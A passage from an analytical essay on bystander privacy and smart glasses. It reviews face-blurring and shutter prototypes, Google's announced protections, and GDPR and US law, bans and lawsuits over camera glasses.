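A defender of the glasses could accept that all these harms are real but call them temporary. People once worried about camera phones too, and now hardly notice them. In 1890, shortly after Kodak had made cameras easy to carry, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about "instantaneous photographs" in a famous article on the right to privacy. Snapshots soon became a normal part of family life.

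Smart glasses resemble camera phones, which also put a small lens within everyone's reach. A minority used the phones to film up women's skirts, while most people photographed their children. Smart glasses have become more acceptable since Google Glass. Gizmodo attributes this partly to better-looking frames and partly to lower expectations of privacy. Meta has suggested that "social learning" will help, which Gizmodo reads as a way of leaving the problem to wearers.

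However, people got used to phone cameras under conditions that don't apply to glasses. Thorin Klosowski of EFF, interviewed by Fortune (2026), points out that people could tell when someone was taking a photo because they saw the phone go up. Over thousands of such moments, they learned that most photos weren't of them and that most photographers stopped when asked. Someone sitting opposite camera glasses usually never finds out what the glasses captured. Years without a known incident could therefore mean either that nothing happened or that nobody found out.

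Safeguards, as well as time, made camera phones acceptable. Japanese phone companies added shutter sounds, and gyms kept phones out of changing rooms. Warren and Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy rather than advising people to get used to Kodaks, and American courts and legislatures gradually adopted versions of that right. This history therefore supports adaptation combined with rules, which is a weaker conclusion than the defender needs.

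The recent evidence is mixed. Millions of people bought the glasses in 2025, but sales don't measure whether bystanders accept them. The backlash grew in 2026 as the glasses became more common. Sulston says that Kmart in Australia stopped selling its cheap version after public pressure, and that people now avoid wearers. He campaigns against the devices, so he may overstate how widespread this is. But Bell (2026) also reports in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* that the criticism has affected owners.

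New technologies often have a bad year, so one doesn't prove that acceptance won't come. To measure a trend, pollsters would have to ask bystanders the same question every few years. The older figures are a poor baseline. Novak cites a 2014 Pew survey in which 53% of Americans thought it would be a change for the worse if most people wore implants or devices that fed them information, but the question wasn't about cameras.

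People will probably get used to seeing the glasses, and to a blind diner using them to read a menu. That would help honest wearers, because fewer of them would be falsely suspected and have to defend themselves. But familiarity wouldn't make the glasses more accurate. If they still misread a nod twice a week, guests who have stopped thinking about the camera are less likely to notice or to ask the wearer to delete the picture.

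## Protection that does not depend on anyone noticing

Guests who have stopped thinking about the camera won't watch for a recording light, and neither will the child at the next table. Some protections work without their attention because the glasses remove part of the picture or switch the camera off before anyone has to object.

### Blurring every face first

*Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Khawaja, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) describes SITARA, a prototype that assumes no one in view has consented. It blurs the faces it finds in each frame and encrypts the original pixels. The wearer gets the blurred video, and the phone can replace each blur with an invented face that follows the real one's movements.

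A guest who wants to appear can have the blur removed, according to SYSNET-LUMS's *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*, the developers' code page. The glasses turn each face into a list of numbers and encrypt that list too. If the wearer asks to restore a face, an independent organisation compares its numbers with those of people who have registered, and releases the key only if the matching person agrees.

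At the birthday dinner, the friend could agree to be shown, while the waiter, the child and the guest who avoids cameras would stay blurred without doing anything. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) also blurs faces before the device stores or sends the video, but it relies on bystanders to signal their wishes, in some versions with a light emitter or a radio tag. SITARA doesn't require bystanders to signal, but anyone who wants to be visible has to register their face with a central organisation. The organisation then matches faces much as NameTag does, but on behalf of the person in the picture instead of the wearer.

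SITARA can protect only the faces it finds. The developers tested it on about 16,500 frames filmed with Ray-Ban Meta-style glasses and compared it with EgoBlur, a blurring tool from Meta:

| Scene | Faces SITARA found | Faces EgoBlur found |
|---|---|---|
| One face | 99.7% | 100% |
| Four faces | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| Five faces | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| Wearer's head moving | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| All frames | 95.3% | 97.4% |

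Four people are in the frame when the cake arrives. At its rate for pictures with four faces, SITARA would leave a total of about two faces clear across every five such pictures.

Blurring also uses power. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that stood in for the glasses, a clip of about ten seconds took 67 joules with blurring and encryption, and 40 without them. If the ratio were the same on real glasses, they would record for about 40% less time on a full battery.

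*See Me If You Can* (2026) reports interviews with nine wearers and nine bystanders. The bystanders considered blurring by default essential and wanted stronger disguises. The wearers found the default limiting and wanted blurring only where it seemed relevant. The paper suggests relaxing the default in private places such as the wearer's home. That would expose guests at a house party, the kind of setting where Wang and colleagues found that wearers' and bystanders' views differed most.

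### Ten clear faces a day

If blurring misses 2% of faces and a wearer passes 500 people a day, ten faces a day stay unblurred. These numbers are illustrative, but the measured miss rates are no better. SITARA's overall rate of 4.7% would leave about 23 unblurred.

Even ten people may be too low an estimate for video, because the tests count faces frame by frame and a passer-by appears in many frames. If misses were independent, someone in view for 50 frames, less than two seconds of ordinary video, would have a 64% chance of being clear in at least one of them, and about 318 of the 500 people would be exposed. But a face that is hard to find in one frame is usually hard to find in the next, so the true figure would lie between ten and 318.

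Some of those faces would be too small or dark for anyone to recognise, and a missed face does little harm if the glasses delete the frame immediately. Misses matter most when the glasses keep or send the picture, and people who believe the software blurs everyone have no reason to check the picture.

### Recognising people without their faces

Both people and software can often recognise someone from behind by their coat or walk. MIRAGE (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers the whole person with a grey rectangle and encrypts the image underneath, as SITARA encrypts faces. A server can then fill the gap with an artificial person, guided by a simplified skeleton of the real person's movements.

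The rectangles worked well against software that identifies people by their body outlines. In a test with 20 people, the software picked the right person 38.2% of the time from the original outlines and 10.9% from the rectangles, about the same as chance. The skeletons revealed more. Among 50 people, an attacker's software identified 90.3% from their original movements. After Umair and colleagues altered the movements and retrained the software on the altered versions, it still identified 26.2%, compared with 1.9% by guessing. Skeletons that preserve someone's gestures evidently also preserve part of their walk.

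MIRAGE found 97.6% of people in its main test. But in scenes meant to show one person, that test counted only that person, as did the SITARA results used for comparison. When Umair and colleagues counted everyone visible, including small figures in the background, the rate fell to 87.4%. The 97.6% rate is therefore least informative about people who are in the picture only by accident, like the child at the next table.

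Even for the intended people, the rectangles covered only 87.8% of each person's visible area when the wearer's head was moving fast, compared with 98.5% on average. This could happen often at a party, where wearers keep turning their heads.

MIRAGE's basic protection took 20.7 seconds to process ten seconds of video on a newer Raspberry Pi. Chips in commercial glasses have AI accelerators that this computer lacks, so they might process video as fast as it is recorded. Umair and colleagues also assume that the wearer can't alter the software on the glasses. That is a large assumption, because people have paid a hobbyist to disable a recording light.

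### Conversation partners and everyone else

Hiding everyone makes an assistant less useful, since it can't caption or describe a person it has covered. *BystandAR* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023), an older system for augmented-reality headsets, tries to hide only the people the wearer isn't interacting with. It uses the wearer's gaze and voice to work out who the wearer is interacting with, leaves that person visible and hides the other faces from apps. Corbett and colleagues call only those other people bystanders.

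Virginia Tech's *New tech addresses augmented reality’s privacy problem* (2024) reports that the system protected over 98% of bystanders in early tests while keeping over 96% of the data about the people the wearer was dealing with. It ran at 52.6 frames a second without sending unprotected images to another device. These results are dated and come from different hardware, but they show that this kind of sorting doesn't need a server. Gao and colleagues point out that a fast-moving face can be exposed between updates. Most smart glasses on sale have no eye tracker, so they would need another way to estimate where the wearer is looking.

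At the birthday dinner, BystandAR would probably hide the child. It would leave the friend visible, and it would stop hiding the guest who hates cameras as soon as the wearer turned to talk to them. It would also stop hiding a waiter who took the wearer's order.

The women whom pickup artists filmed would have had no protection, because the men were looking at them and talking to them. A wearer's attention to someone is reasonable evidence that the assistant needs to see that person, but not that the person has agreed to be recorded.

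### A camera that switches itself off

*Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023) lists PrivacEye (2019) among earlier defences. PrivacEye puts a mechanical shutter over the camera of an eye-tracking headset. Software uses the camera image and the wearer's eye movements to classify situations as sensitive or not, and closes the shutter for sensitive ones.

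A closed shutter blocks the camera's entire view, including the faces that blurring would miss. But the camera can no longer show when the sensitive situation has ended, so PrivacEye relies on eye movements alone to decide when to reopen the shutter. Eye movements are a weak clue, because someone reading a hospital letter may move their eyes much like someone reading a menu. The software learned what was sensitive from wearers' judgments, so it cannot account for a guest who simply dislikes being photographed. PrivacEye also leaves the microphone on.

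The phone compares its location with a list of places such as clinics, schools and changing rooms, and disables the glasses' camera there. This requires no camera image and protects everyone inside, including people no face detector would find.

Location is imprecise, though. A phone may not be able to tell a gym's changing room from the café next door, and the list won't include a friend's bathroom or the table where someone is describing a miscarriage. In *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN story carried by KSL, Google's Juston Payne adds that a wearer could put the phone in airplane mode and that using location data raises its own privacy concerns.

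A designer could stop wearers from using airplane mode to get around location-based blocking by disabling the camera whenever its location is unknown. But this would also disable it for a hiker with no signal or a blind traveller in an underground station. Restaurants could instead transmit a "no capture" signal at the door, if manufacturers agreed to obey it. The signal would protect the waiter on every shift without revealing the wearer's location to a company.

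### Keeping images on the device, or not taking them

On-device processing keeps the picture away from the company's servers and from reviewers like those in Nairobi, but it removes nothing from the picture itself. The wearer can still save, search and share whatever the glasses store, so on-device processing does little for someone who fears the wearer more than the company.

Running the assistant on the glasses also limits what it can do, because glasses can't run the largest AI models. Developers can divide the work, with a small program on the glasses hiding people before a server receives the image. MIRAGE does this, and its person detector is tiny compared with language models. An assistant could still recognise a cake with candles in a frame where every person is a grey box, and perhaps suggest a photo. But if it saved the original frame once the wearer accepted, the photo would show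 everyone the program had hidden.

A more reliable approach is to use a sensor that never produces a full image, such as the motion sensors that already track the wearer's head. A very low-resolution heat sensor might show that several people are sitting around something hot without showing who they are, although it might mistake a pot of hot food for a birthday cake.

The Even G2 glasses go furthest by leaving out the camera, Gizmodo reports. This stops even a malicious wearer from using them to photograph people, and no software update can change that. A microphone could still record bystanders, and without a camera the glasses can't read a letter to a blind wearer.

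### What Google announced in November 2026

On November 12, Izadi (2026), in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*, set out protections for Google's new glasses. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, and the CNN story give the details. Besides a recording light that blocks capture when covered, they include these measures:

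| Measure | What Google states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Face redaction | The glasses hide bystanders' faces before Gemini processes an image | Photos and videos that the wearer saves still show faces |
| Limits on data use | Images from questions to Gemini stay out of the user's Gemini history, AI training and ad targeting | Bystanders can't check what happens on a server |
| Encryption | Data is encrypted on the glasses and on the way to the phone or cloud | The wearer can still open and share saved pictures |
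| Directional microphones | They focus on the wearer's voice by default | Nearby speech may still get through |
| App rules | Google Play bans apps that use the camera for real-time facial identification or social livestreaming | Someone can still run a saved picture through a face search engine |

Wearers must also agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of those who break the terms. Izadi told CNN that Google has no plans to add facial recognition.

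Outsiders have tested very little of this. The glasses have not reached buyers, and the demonstration CNN describes consisted of asking Gemini for a mocktail recipe based on ingredients on a table. Pogorelec calls the redaction, tamper detection and voice focus "design intentions" and advises readers to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Private AI Compute, Google's more secure system for processing data in the cloud, is not yet available on the glasses. In July, eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026) called for clearer guidance on how anyone could audit the glasses.

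If the redaction works, the assistant would receive a picture without faces, which is an improvement on what Meta's reviewers reportedly saw. But Ruth's dress and her glass of water would still be in the frame, and anyone who had been at the party could identify her. Stinson (2026), in *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public*, writes that Gemini can offer suggestions based on the wearer's surroundings. If it offered to photograph the cake, redaction would apply to the image that prompted the offer but not to the photo the absent friend receives.

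### Looking in order to look away

Better engineering can reduce the errors in all these systems, but a device that protects people selectively still has to analyse something to determine what to protect, as SITARA does when it processes a face to blur it.

Suppose a patient wears camera glasses in the waiting room of a fertility clinic, where a couple are hugging after good news. An assistant that looks for happy moments might suggest a photo, because the scene resembles a birthday. Its designer can program it never to suggest photos in clinics, but it must first recognise that it is in one. It could do this from the camera image, which means it has already processed the couple, or from location, which requires the phone to register that the wearer is at a fertility clinic.

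The order of the steps makes a large difference. If the clinic rule came at the end of a chain like Sensible Agent's, a server would receive the couple's picture even though the assistant would then offer nothing. A small program on the glasses could instead check for a clinic first, produce a single yes or no, and delete the frame. That is much closer to how a car uses its camera to brake for a pedestrian, and few patients would have reason to mind. But a developer who wanted to measure how well the rule worked would be tempted to log each withheld offer, and the log would amount to a list of clinic visits.

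Messages raise the same problem. Google's *Evolving expectations of what's possible* states that Gemini "generally avoids making proactive assumptions about sensitive topics". Software that leaves Ruth's water out of a draft because it hints at pregnancy has to connect the water with pregnancy first. A cruder rule, such as never describing what other people eat or drink, doesn't require that inference. It would also block some harmless sentences, but that seems acceptable.

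### Protection that bystanders can't see

The couple in the waiting room can't tell whether the glasses are protecting them. As with deletion, glasses that blur every face look the same from outside as glasses that blur none, and a withheld suggestion looks the same as no suggestion or one that the wearer accepted with a nod. Automatic protection can therefore prevent a harmful picture without making anyone less suspicious, and the couple may still stop hugging and leave the room.

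At a dinner, the wearer can show the guests a picture in which everyone is blurred. But if the wearer can turn the blurring off, this isn't good evidence that the next picture will be blurred too.

Bystanders can see when PrivacEye's shutter is closed, but it reopens by itself, so they would have to keep watching it. A lens cover that the wearer puts on and leaves on would reassure the couple in the waiting room more than an assistant that correctly offers no photo.

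## Who is responsible in law

A lens cover protects the people at the table only if the wearer uses it. Suppose a wearer in a restaurant leaves the lens uncovered and nods when the assistant offers to photograph the cake, and the guest who hates cameras ends up in the picture. Any of four parties might be held responsible for the photo: the wearer, who accepted the offer; the manufacturer, which built the glasses to treat a nod as acceptance; the AI provider, which ran the model that proposed the photo; and the restaurant owner, who allowed the glasses inside. The manufacturer and the AI provider can be different companies, since Samsung's glasses run Google's Gemini.

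### A photo the wearer accepted

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), puts most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs a legal ground for using someone's data, must tell that person about it, and may have to delete the data on request.

The EDPB's statement of October 13 explains how these rules apply to smart glasses. The board calls its views "preliminary reflections", and Rijo notes that the statement came without a public consultation and names no manufacturer. A court or a national regulator could still reach a different conclusion.

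The GDPR doesn't apply to people who use data for a purely personal or household activity. One of the board's examples is a user who shares a photo only with a friend or family member, which is what the wearer does with the cake picture. So neither the guest nor the waiter has a claim against the wearer under the GDPR. If the wearer posts the picture on a public Instagram account, the exemption ends and the wearer becomes a controller. The exemption also ends if the wearer uses the glasses for professional or political purposes, so a food critic who photographs the cake for a review has duties under the GDPR.

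The board wants a narrow reading of this exemption. It cites a 2014 ruling in which the EU's highest court decided that a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš, was not engaged in a purely personal activity when his security camera also filmed the street. Taking a birthday snapshot is very different from running a fixed camera day and night, but using glasses that analyse a whole restaurant for three hours is somewhat more similar. The exemption may therefore cover the photo but not the sensing that led to it.

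The Dutch regulator seems to go further. According to *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (Gore-Langton, 2026), it has warned that wearers may not share images unless everyone in them has given permission. Taken literally, this would forbid the message to the absent friend, which the board's statement exempts, but the regulator may have had public posts in mind.

Wearers whose personal use is exempt from the GDPR must still obey other laws, and the EDPB mentions criminal, civil and labour law. New Zealand has a similar exception for personal use, but its Office of the Privacy Commissioner says the exception doesn't cover anything "highly offensive". Whether footage is highly offensive depends on how it was filmed, how sensitive it is and how vulnerable the person in it is, and disabling the warning light counts against the wearer. A photo of a guest beside a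 cake would clearly not be highly offensive.

The restaurant's owner is probably not responsible for the photo either, because the owner didn't decide why or how to take it. This would change if the restaurant gave its waiters smart glasses for work. In New Zealand, the employer is then responsible for what the waiters collect with them, but employees who use their own glasses for their own purposes are responsible themselves. An owner can also forbid the glasses, and the Dutch regulator has urged cafés and festivals to do so.

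### What the companies owe bystanders

The household exemption covers the wearer but not the companies that provide the glasses and their AI. The board says that a manufacturer or AI provider can be a controller in its own right, particularly when the provider analyses an image with other people in it to answer the wearer's question. If a company analysed the frame of the candles at the dinner on its own server, it would be a controller for that analysis. The wearer nodded only after the analysis, so the nod can't transfer responsibility for it to the wearer.

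For the same reason, the board says that these companies "should not rely on the users' actions" to inform bystanders. Whoever decides on the processing has that duty, so a wearer who shows friends how the recording light works, as Meta advises, doesn't fulfil it for Meta. Making customers promise to ask permission, as Google does, doesn't release a company from its own duties either.

The companies need a legal ground too. Consent is unlikely to work, because they have no relationship with the people in view. SmarterArticles quotes the board's view that consent given after a recording "would not be valid", so a company can't film the waiter first and ask him later. That leaves legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent if it has a genuine need and the other person's interests don't outweigh that need. The board doesn't rule this out, but it thinks companies would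 find it particularly hard to justify AI training, or commercial uses beyond the service the wearer explicitly requested.

An assistant that makes suggestions does not fit this test well, because nobody requests the individual suggestions. The company could argue that the wearer requested the whole service by switching suggestions on. That is a fair point about the wearer, but it would make a single change of settings the justification for analysing strangers for hours.

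The June 2026 summary by the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities shows that regulators elsewhere reason similarly. Britain's regulator says companies may not collect and store data "just in case" it proves useful. An assistant that discards every frame without a cake could probably satisfy this rule, but one that keeps notes on the evening in case the wearer asks about it next month would have more trouble.

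Some advertising screens photograph passers-by, estimate their age or gender and choose an advertisement to match. Japan's regulator says a business using these screens must tell people why it uses the images and use them only for that purpose, even if it deletes them immediately. If the same reasoning applies to glasses, deleting the pictures wouldn't free Meta from its duties when its glasses use super sensing.

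Responsibility is harder to assign when the glasses process pictures on the device, because the company may never receive them. Selling a device doesn't by itself make a company a controller. But in 2018 the EU's highest court found that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could share responsibility for notes its members took while preaching from door to door, even if it had no access to the notes. A maker that decides what the glasses look for, and when, could similarly share responsibility.

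### A proposed change to the GDPR

The rules on AI training may soon loosen. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) describes the data omnibus, a package of amendments on which the EU's member states agreed their position in October. Their text would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for training AI models and drop an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. People would instead rely on Article 21 of the GDPR, which sometimes lets a company keep using their data despite an objection.

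Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this would reduce people's control over their data. But Article 21 is already in force, so the member states are refusing to add a right rather than taking one away. The change to the legal ground may matter more, because a company could cite a law that names AI training as a legitimate aim, though it would probably still have to weigh its interests against those of bystanders. The text was still a proposal in early December.

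Neither version of the right to object helps the guest at the birthday dinner much, because the guest may not know about the filming. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against digital violence, told Soares, "The first hurdle is: Do you know that you are filmed?"

### If nobody meant to take the photo

Suppose the glasses take a photo when the wearer was only nodding at a friend's story. The wearer didn't want the photo and may not know that it exists, so it makes little sense to say that the wearer decided why or how to take it. The companies chose what counts as a nod, what level of certainty the software requires, and whether it prompts the wearer again before storing anything. Under the board's test, the companies are therefore more clearly responsible for an accidental photo than for one the wearer wanted.

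A company might reply that it didn't intend the photo either. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. But a company that had measured its software's error rate could hardly call a mistaken photo unforeseeable, even if nobody can tell which nod the software will misread. The hypothetical assistant that asks first would take about two mistaken photos a week for each wearer, or more than 100 million a year for a million wearers.

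The guest could also claim compensation. Under the GDPR, a controller that breaks the rules and causes damage has to pay unless it proves it was in no way responsible. But the guest has to show some damage, and compensation for one awkward photo is unlikely to cover a lawyer's fee. A regulator or a collective lawsuit is better suited to small harms that affect many people.

Once the wearer finds a photo taken by mistake, keeping it is a choice. Posting it publicly makes the wearer a data controller, just as if they had taken it deliberately.

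The US federal law against secretly recording conversations covers only intentional recording, so a wearer whose glasses switched themselves on hasn't broken it.

Bystanders may do better to argue that the company should have foreseen the problem. Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, discusses the glasses left on a bedside table, which filmed the wearer's partner as she changed. The firm notes that nothing had malfunctioned. It advises companies to expect courts to ask whether an unexpected use was foreseeable enough from the design that the product should have been designed differently. This is the lawyers' prediction, and bystanders cannot yet rely on it as a rule. 何 reports that Indian courts also have no precedent on whether the maker is liable, although a digital rights group has twice sent Meta legal notices.

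### The American patchwork

People in the United States are generally free to film what they can see in public. Existing privacy laws mostly don't cover video recorded in public and in many semi-public places, according to the Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law*. A restaurant can set its own rules, but if it hasn't, a guest who objects to being filmed probably has no legal claim against the wearer.

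Sound has more legal protection than images because wiretap laws restrict the recording of private conversations but don't apply to silent video. Federal law and most states require only one participant's consent, which can be the wearer's. Eleven states require everyone's consent, by the Atlantic Council's count, so the same video of a dinner conversation, recorded with sound, could be legal in one state and illegal in another.

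The Atlantic Council concludes that wiretap law can help bystanders only in those eleven states, which seems slightly too pessimistic. Even in other states, if the glasses pick up a quiet conversation at the next table, the wearer isn't part of it and can't consent for anyone. However, these laws protect only conversations that people can reasonably expect to be private, and a court may decide that people talking in a crowded restaurant can't expect that.

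Illinois has the strictest law on biometric data. Companies must get people's consent before collecting their faceprints, and people can sue companies that don't. If a feature like NameTag had made a faceprint of a Chicago waiter, the company would probably have needed his permission. The law doesn't cover an ordinary photo of him. The Atlantic Council asks whether such laws apply when a faceprint never leaves the device, since most legislators had central databases in mind.

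The reports about reviewers in Nairobi led two buyers to file *Bartone v. Meta* in a federal court in California on March 4, 2026. They argue that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled them about where their recordings went and who might see them. Meta answers that recordings stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them, and that its terms disclose the human review. Barnes & Thornburg reported in April that the court had not ruled on the merits and would hold its first case management conference in June.

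The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who bought the glasses. If they win, the court could order changes that also help bystanders, but the money would go to buyers. The woman who changed in front of the bedside table would get none of it unless she had bought a pair.

California's legislature tried a more direct approach, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 30. Austin (2026), in *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, reports that the bill would have done three main things:

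- It would have penalised people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in changing rooms, doctors' offices and similar places.
- From 2028, it would have required makers of wearable recorders to include a light or another signal for video and sound.
- It would have banned the sale of products that help people hide the signal.

Newsom objected that the bill defined wearable recording devices too broadly and that California already forbids recording people without consent in private places. The existing ban covers a man who films in a changing room, but it doesn't require manufacturers to fit a recording light or stop shops from selling stickers that hide one, so his second objection applies to only part of the bill. A narrower bill might survive, since Newsom accepts that wearable cameras create privacy risks (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*).

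A Pennsylvania bill would require a visible recording signal. The Atlantic Council objects that the bill leaves bystanders to catch violations and ignores the trade in removing recording lights. The Council wants Congress to pass a national biometric law that covers images, protects bystanders as well as users, and lets people have their data erased.

### Bans and attempts to get them

Some authorities have decided to ban camera glasses from certain places, and Norway has the broadest plan. Its government wants a temporary ban in parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres, schools, healthcare facilities, gyms and other public places, but private use would stay legal, according to Slashdot's *Norway Plans Temporary Ban on Smart Glasses* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. Telecompaper's *Norwegian govt plans interim ban on AI glasses in certain public places* reports that an expert group would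 advise on permanent rules. Parliament still had to approve the plan when the government announced it in October.

| Where | What the measure covers | Status when reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Many public places, temporarily | Government proposal, October 2026 | Slashdot |
| Oslo | Camera glasses in schools | In force | 何 |
| Hamburg | Public transport and swimming pools | State parliament called for a ban on September 2 | Soares |
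| New York | Courts | In force | Atlantic Council |
| Several Australian cities | Council-owned places such as pools and playgrounds | In force | CIVICUS Lens |

In July, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a plan to ban the use of Meta's glasses in public spaces. Noerr criticises calls for such bans and argues that the household exemption permits purely private use, at least under data protection law. This is right about a wearer who photographs a friend, but the exemption doesn't protect a company that analyses the same scene.

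In August, the campaign group HateAid also filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. It wants Germany to ban the sale of one Ray-Ban Meta model. German law already forbids the sale of spying devices disguised as everyday objects. In 2017, the authorities used an earlier version of this rule against My Friend Cayla, a doll with a hidden microphone. Glasses with a recording light are a less obvious case, because the maker can argue that the light reveals the camera.

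On November 24, Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. Like *Bartone*, this case is about what customers knew when they bought the glasses, but it could help bystanders if a clear warning in the shop changed how people used them.

In the Netherlands, the consumers' association Consumentenbond and two campaign groups, Offlimits and The Firewall, took Meta to court in Amsterdam. According to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor rechter* (2026), they want sales of the glasses to stop for as long as people can record secretly with them. They also want changes to glasses already sold and a ban on training AI with recordings of people in the Netherlands. Darroch (2026) reports in *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* that the campaigners argue the glasses breach criminal laws against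 photographing and filming people without consent.

The court heard the case on November 26, and Soares expects a ruling by December 24. For now, the Dutch regulator advises consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use, but it doesn't think an outright ban is the solution. The Dutch cabinet also saw no reason for a general ban.

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, agrees that safeguards are needed but has expressed confidence in the existing rules.

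### Enforce, redesign or ban

Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, shares that confidence about American law. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, and argues that the wrong is secret filming, whether someone does it with glasses, a phone or a camera in a button. Legislators can cover all three with one law against secret filming, which they don't have to rewrite for new devices. If they regulate the device instead, they have to define it, which is where California's bill ran into trouble.

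New York's courts bar smart glasses, but they also ban filming with phones, so Ambrose sees no need for a separate legal framework for the glasses. Legislators could ban hiding the recording light, modelling the law on existing bans on radar jammers and on number-plate covers that defeat toll cameras. Ambrose does, however, want a comprehensive federal privacy law.

This approach works best against a man who films in a changing room. It is much less useful in the case of the birthday dinner, because in most American states an assistant that silently monitors the whole restaurant breaks no enforceable law.

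European regulators put the main duty on the companies. The best reason for this is that a manufacturer can improve the signal or the nod detector once for millions of wearers. If the duty fell mainly on wearers, each of them would have to remember to explain the glasses, including those who would rather not. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which for a misread nod is surely the company.

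Meta told the Amsterdam court that a supplier isn't responsible for misuse, and that anyone determined to misuse a product can do so, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta* (2026). This is a reasonable defence against blame for what a pickup artist does with the glasses. It doesn't cover analysis that Meta carries out itself, or photos that nobody meant to take, because a manufacturer is still responsible for how its own product works.

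Campaigners for bans think better signals would not solve the main problem. In The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*, Eric Smit asks why anyone would hide a lens in the glasses if not to film people unnoticed. A ban at a swimming pool protects a child who has never heard of smart glasses, and nobody has to notice a recording light or go to court afterwards. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch would ban the glasses in places such as hospitals, schools and pools, but he also wants duties for makers and platforms, and access for disabled people who would benefit.

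Bans on smart glasses in particular places are hard to enforce when the glasses look ordinary. In a HateAid study that Soares cites, 65% of adults couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from normal ones, and staff who enforce a ban, such as lifeguards, might have the same difficulty. A sales ban avoids this problem but takes the product away from everyone, including the large majority who, Meta says, bought it for legitimate reasons.

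If the Dutch campaigners want sales to stop only while secret recording is possible, Meta could resume sales by redesigning the glasses to prevent it, which is close to what the regulators want.

### Facts and values

This dispute is partly about facts, because existing law can be enforced only if victims or witnesses notice what happened. The same HateAid study found that 61% of adults didn't recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. HateAid is a party to the dispute, but the Hamburg investigators were also unimpressed by the light. If most bystanders can't tell that they are being filmed, most offences will never reach the police, however good the law is.

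The two sides in Amsterdam also disagree about what the glasses can do. Meta told the court that nobody can use them for face recognition, while The Firewall's *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt* says people can do so fairly easily. They may be talking about different things, since Meta has removed its own recognition code from the app, but the two Harvard students needed only the camera and an outside search engine.

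Nobody knows how much secret filming a ban would prevent. Meta argues that a ban would solve nothing because other companies sell similar glasses. That objection is weaker against a rule that covers every company, though some offenders would surely switch to hidden cameras even then. If Norway's ban takes effect, researchers could compare reports of secret filming before and after it.

Better evidence wouldn't fully settle the dispute, which is partly about how much inconvenience honest people should bear to protect others. Suppose all sides agreed that one wearer in 200 films people secretly. ITIF would punish that wearer and leave the other 199 alone. The regulators would have the company change all 200 pairs. Many campaigners would keep all 200 wearers out of the swimming pool, because they think a child's claim not to be filmed there outweighs a swimmer's wish to wear the glasses.

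They would also disagree about the misread nod. Someone who thinks people give up any claim to their image in public will see the photo as a harmless glitch, but someone who thinks the guest was entitled to stay out of it will want the company held responsible, even if nobody ever looks at the picture.

The choice is hardest where a ban would most harm a disabled person. Norway's list includes museums and shopping centres, where a blind visitor has good reason to want a description of what is in front of them. A ban with no exemption would deny them that description because other people misuse the same camera. If there were an exemption, they might have to explain their eyesight to a guard at the door, and other visitors would still be in the camera's view.
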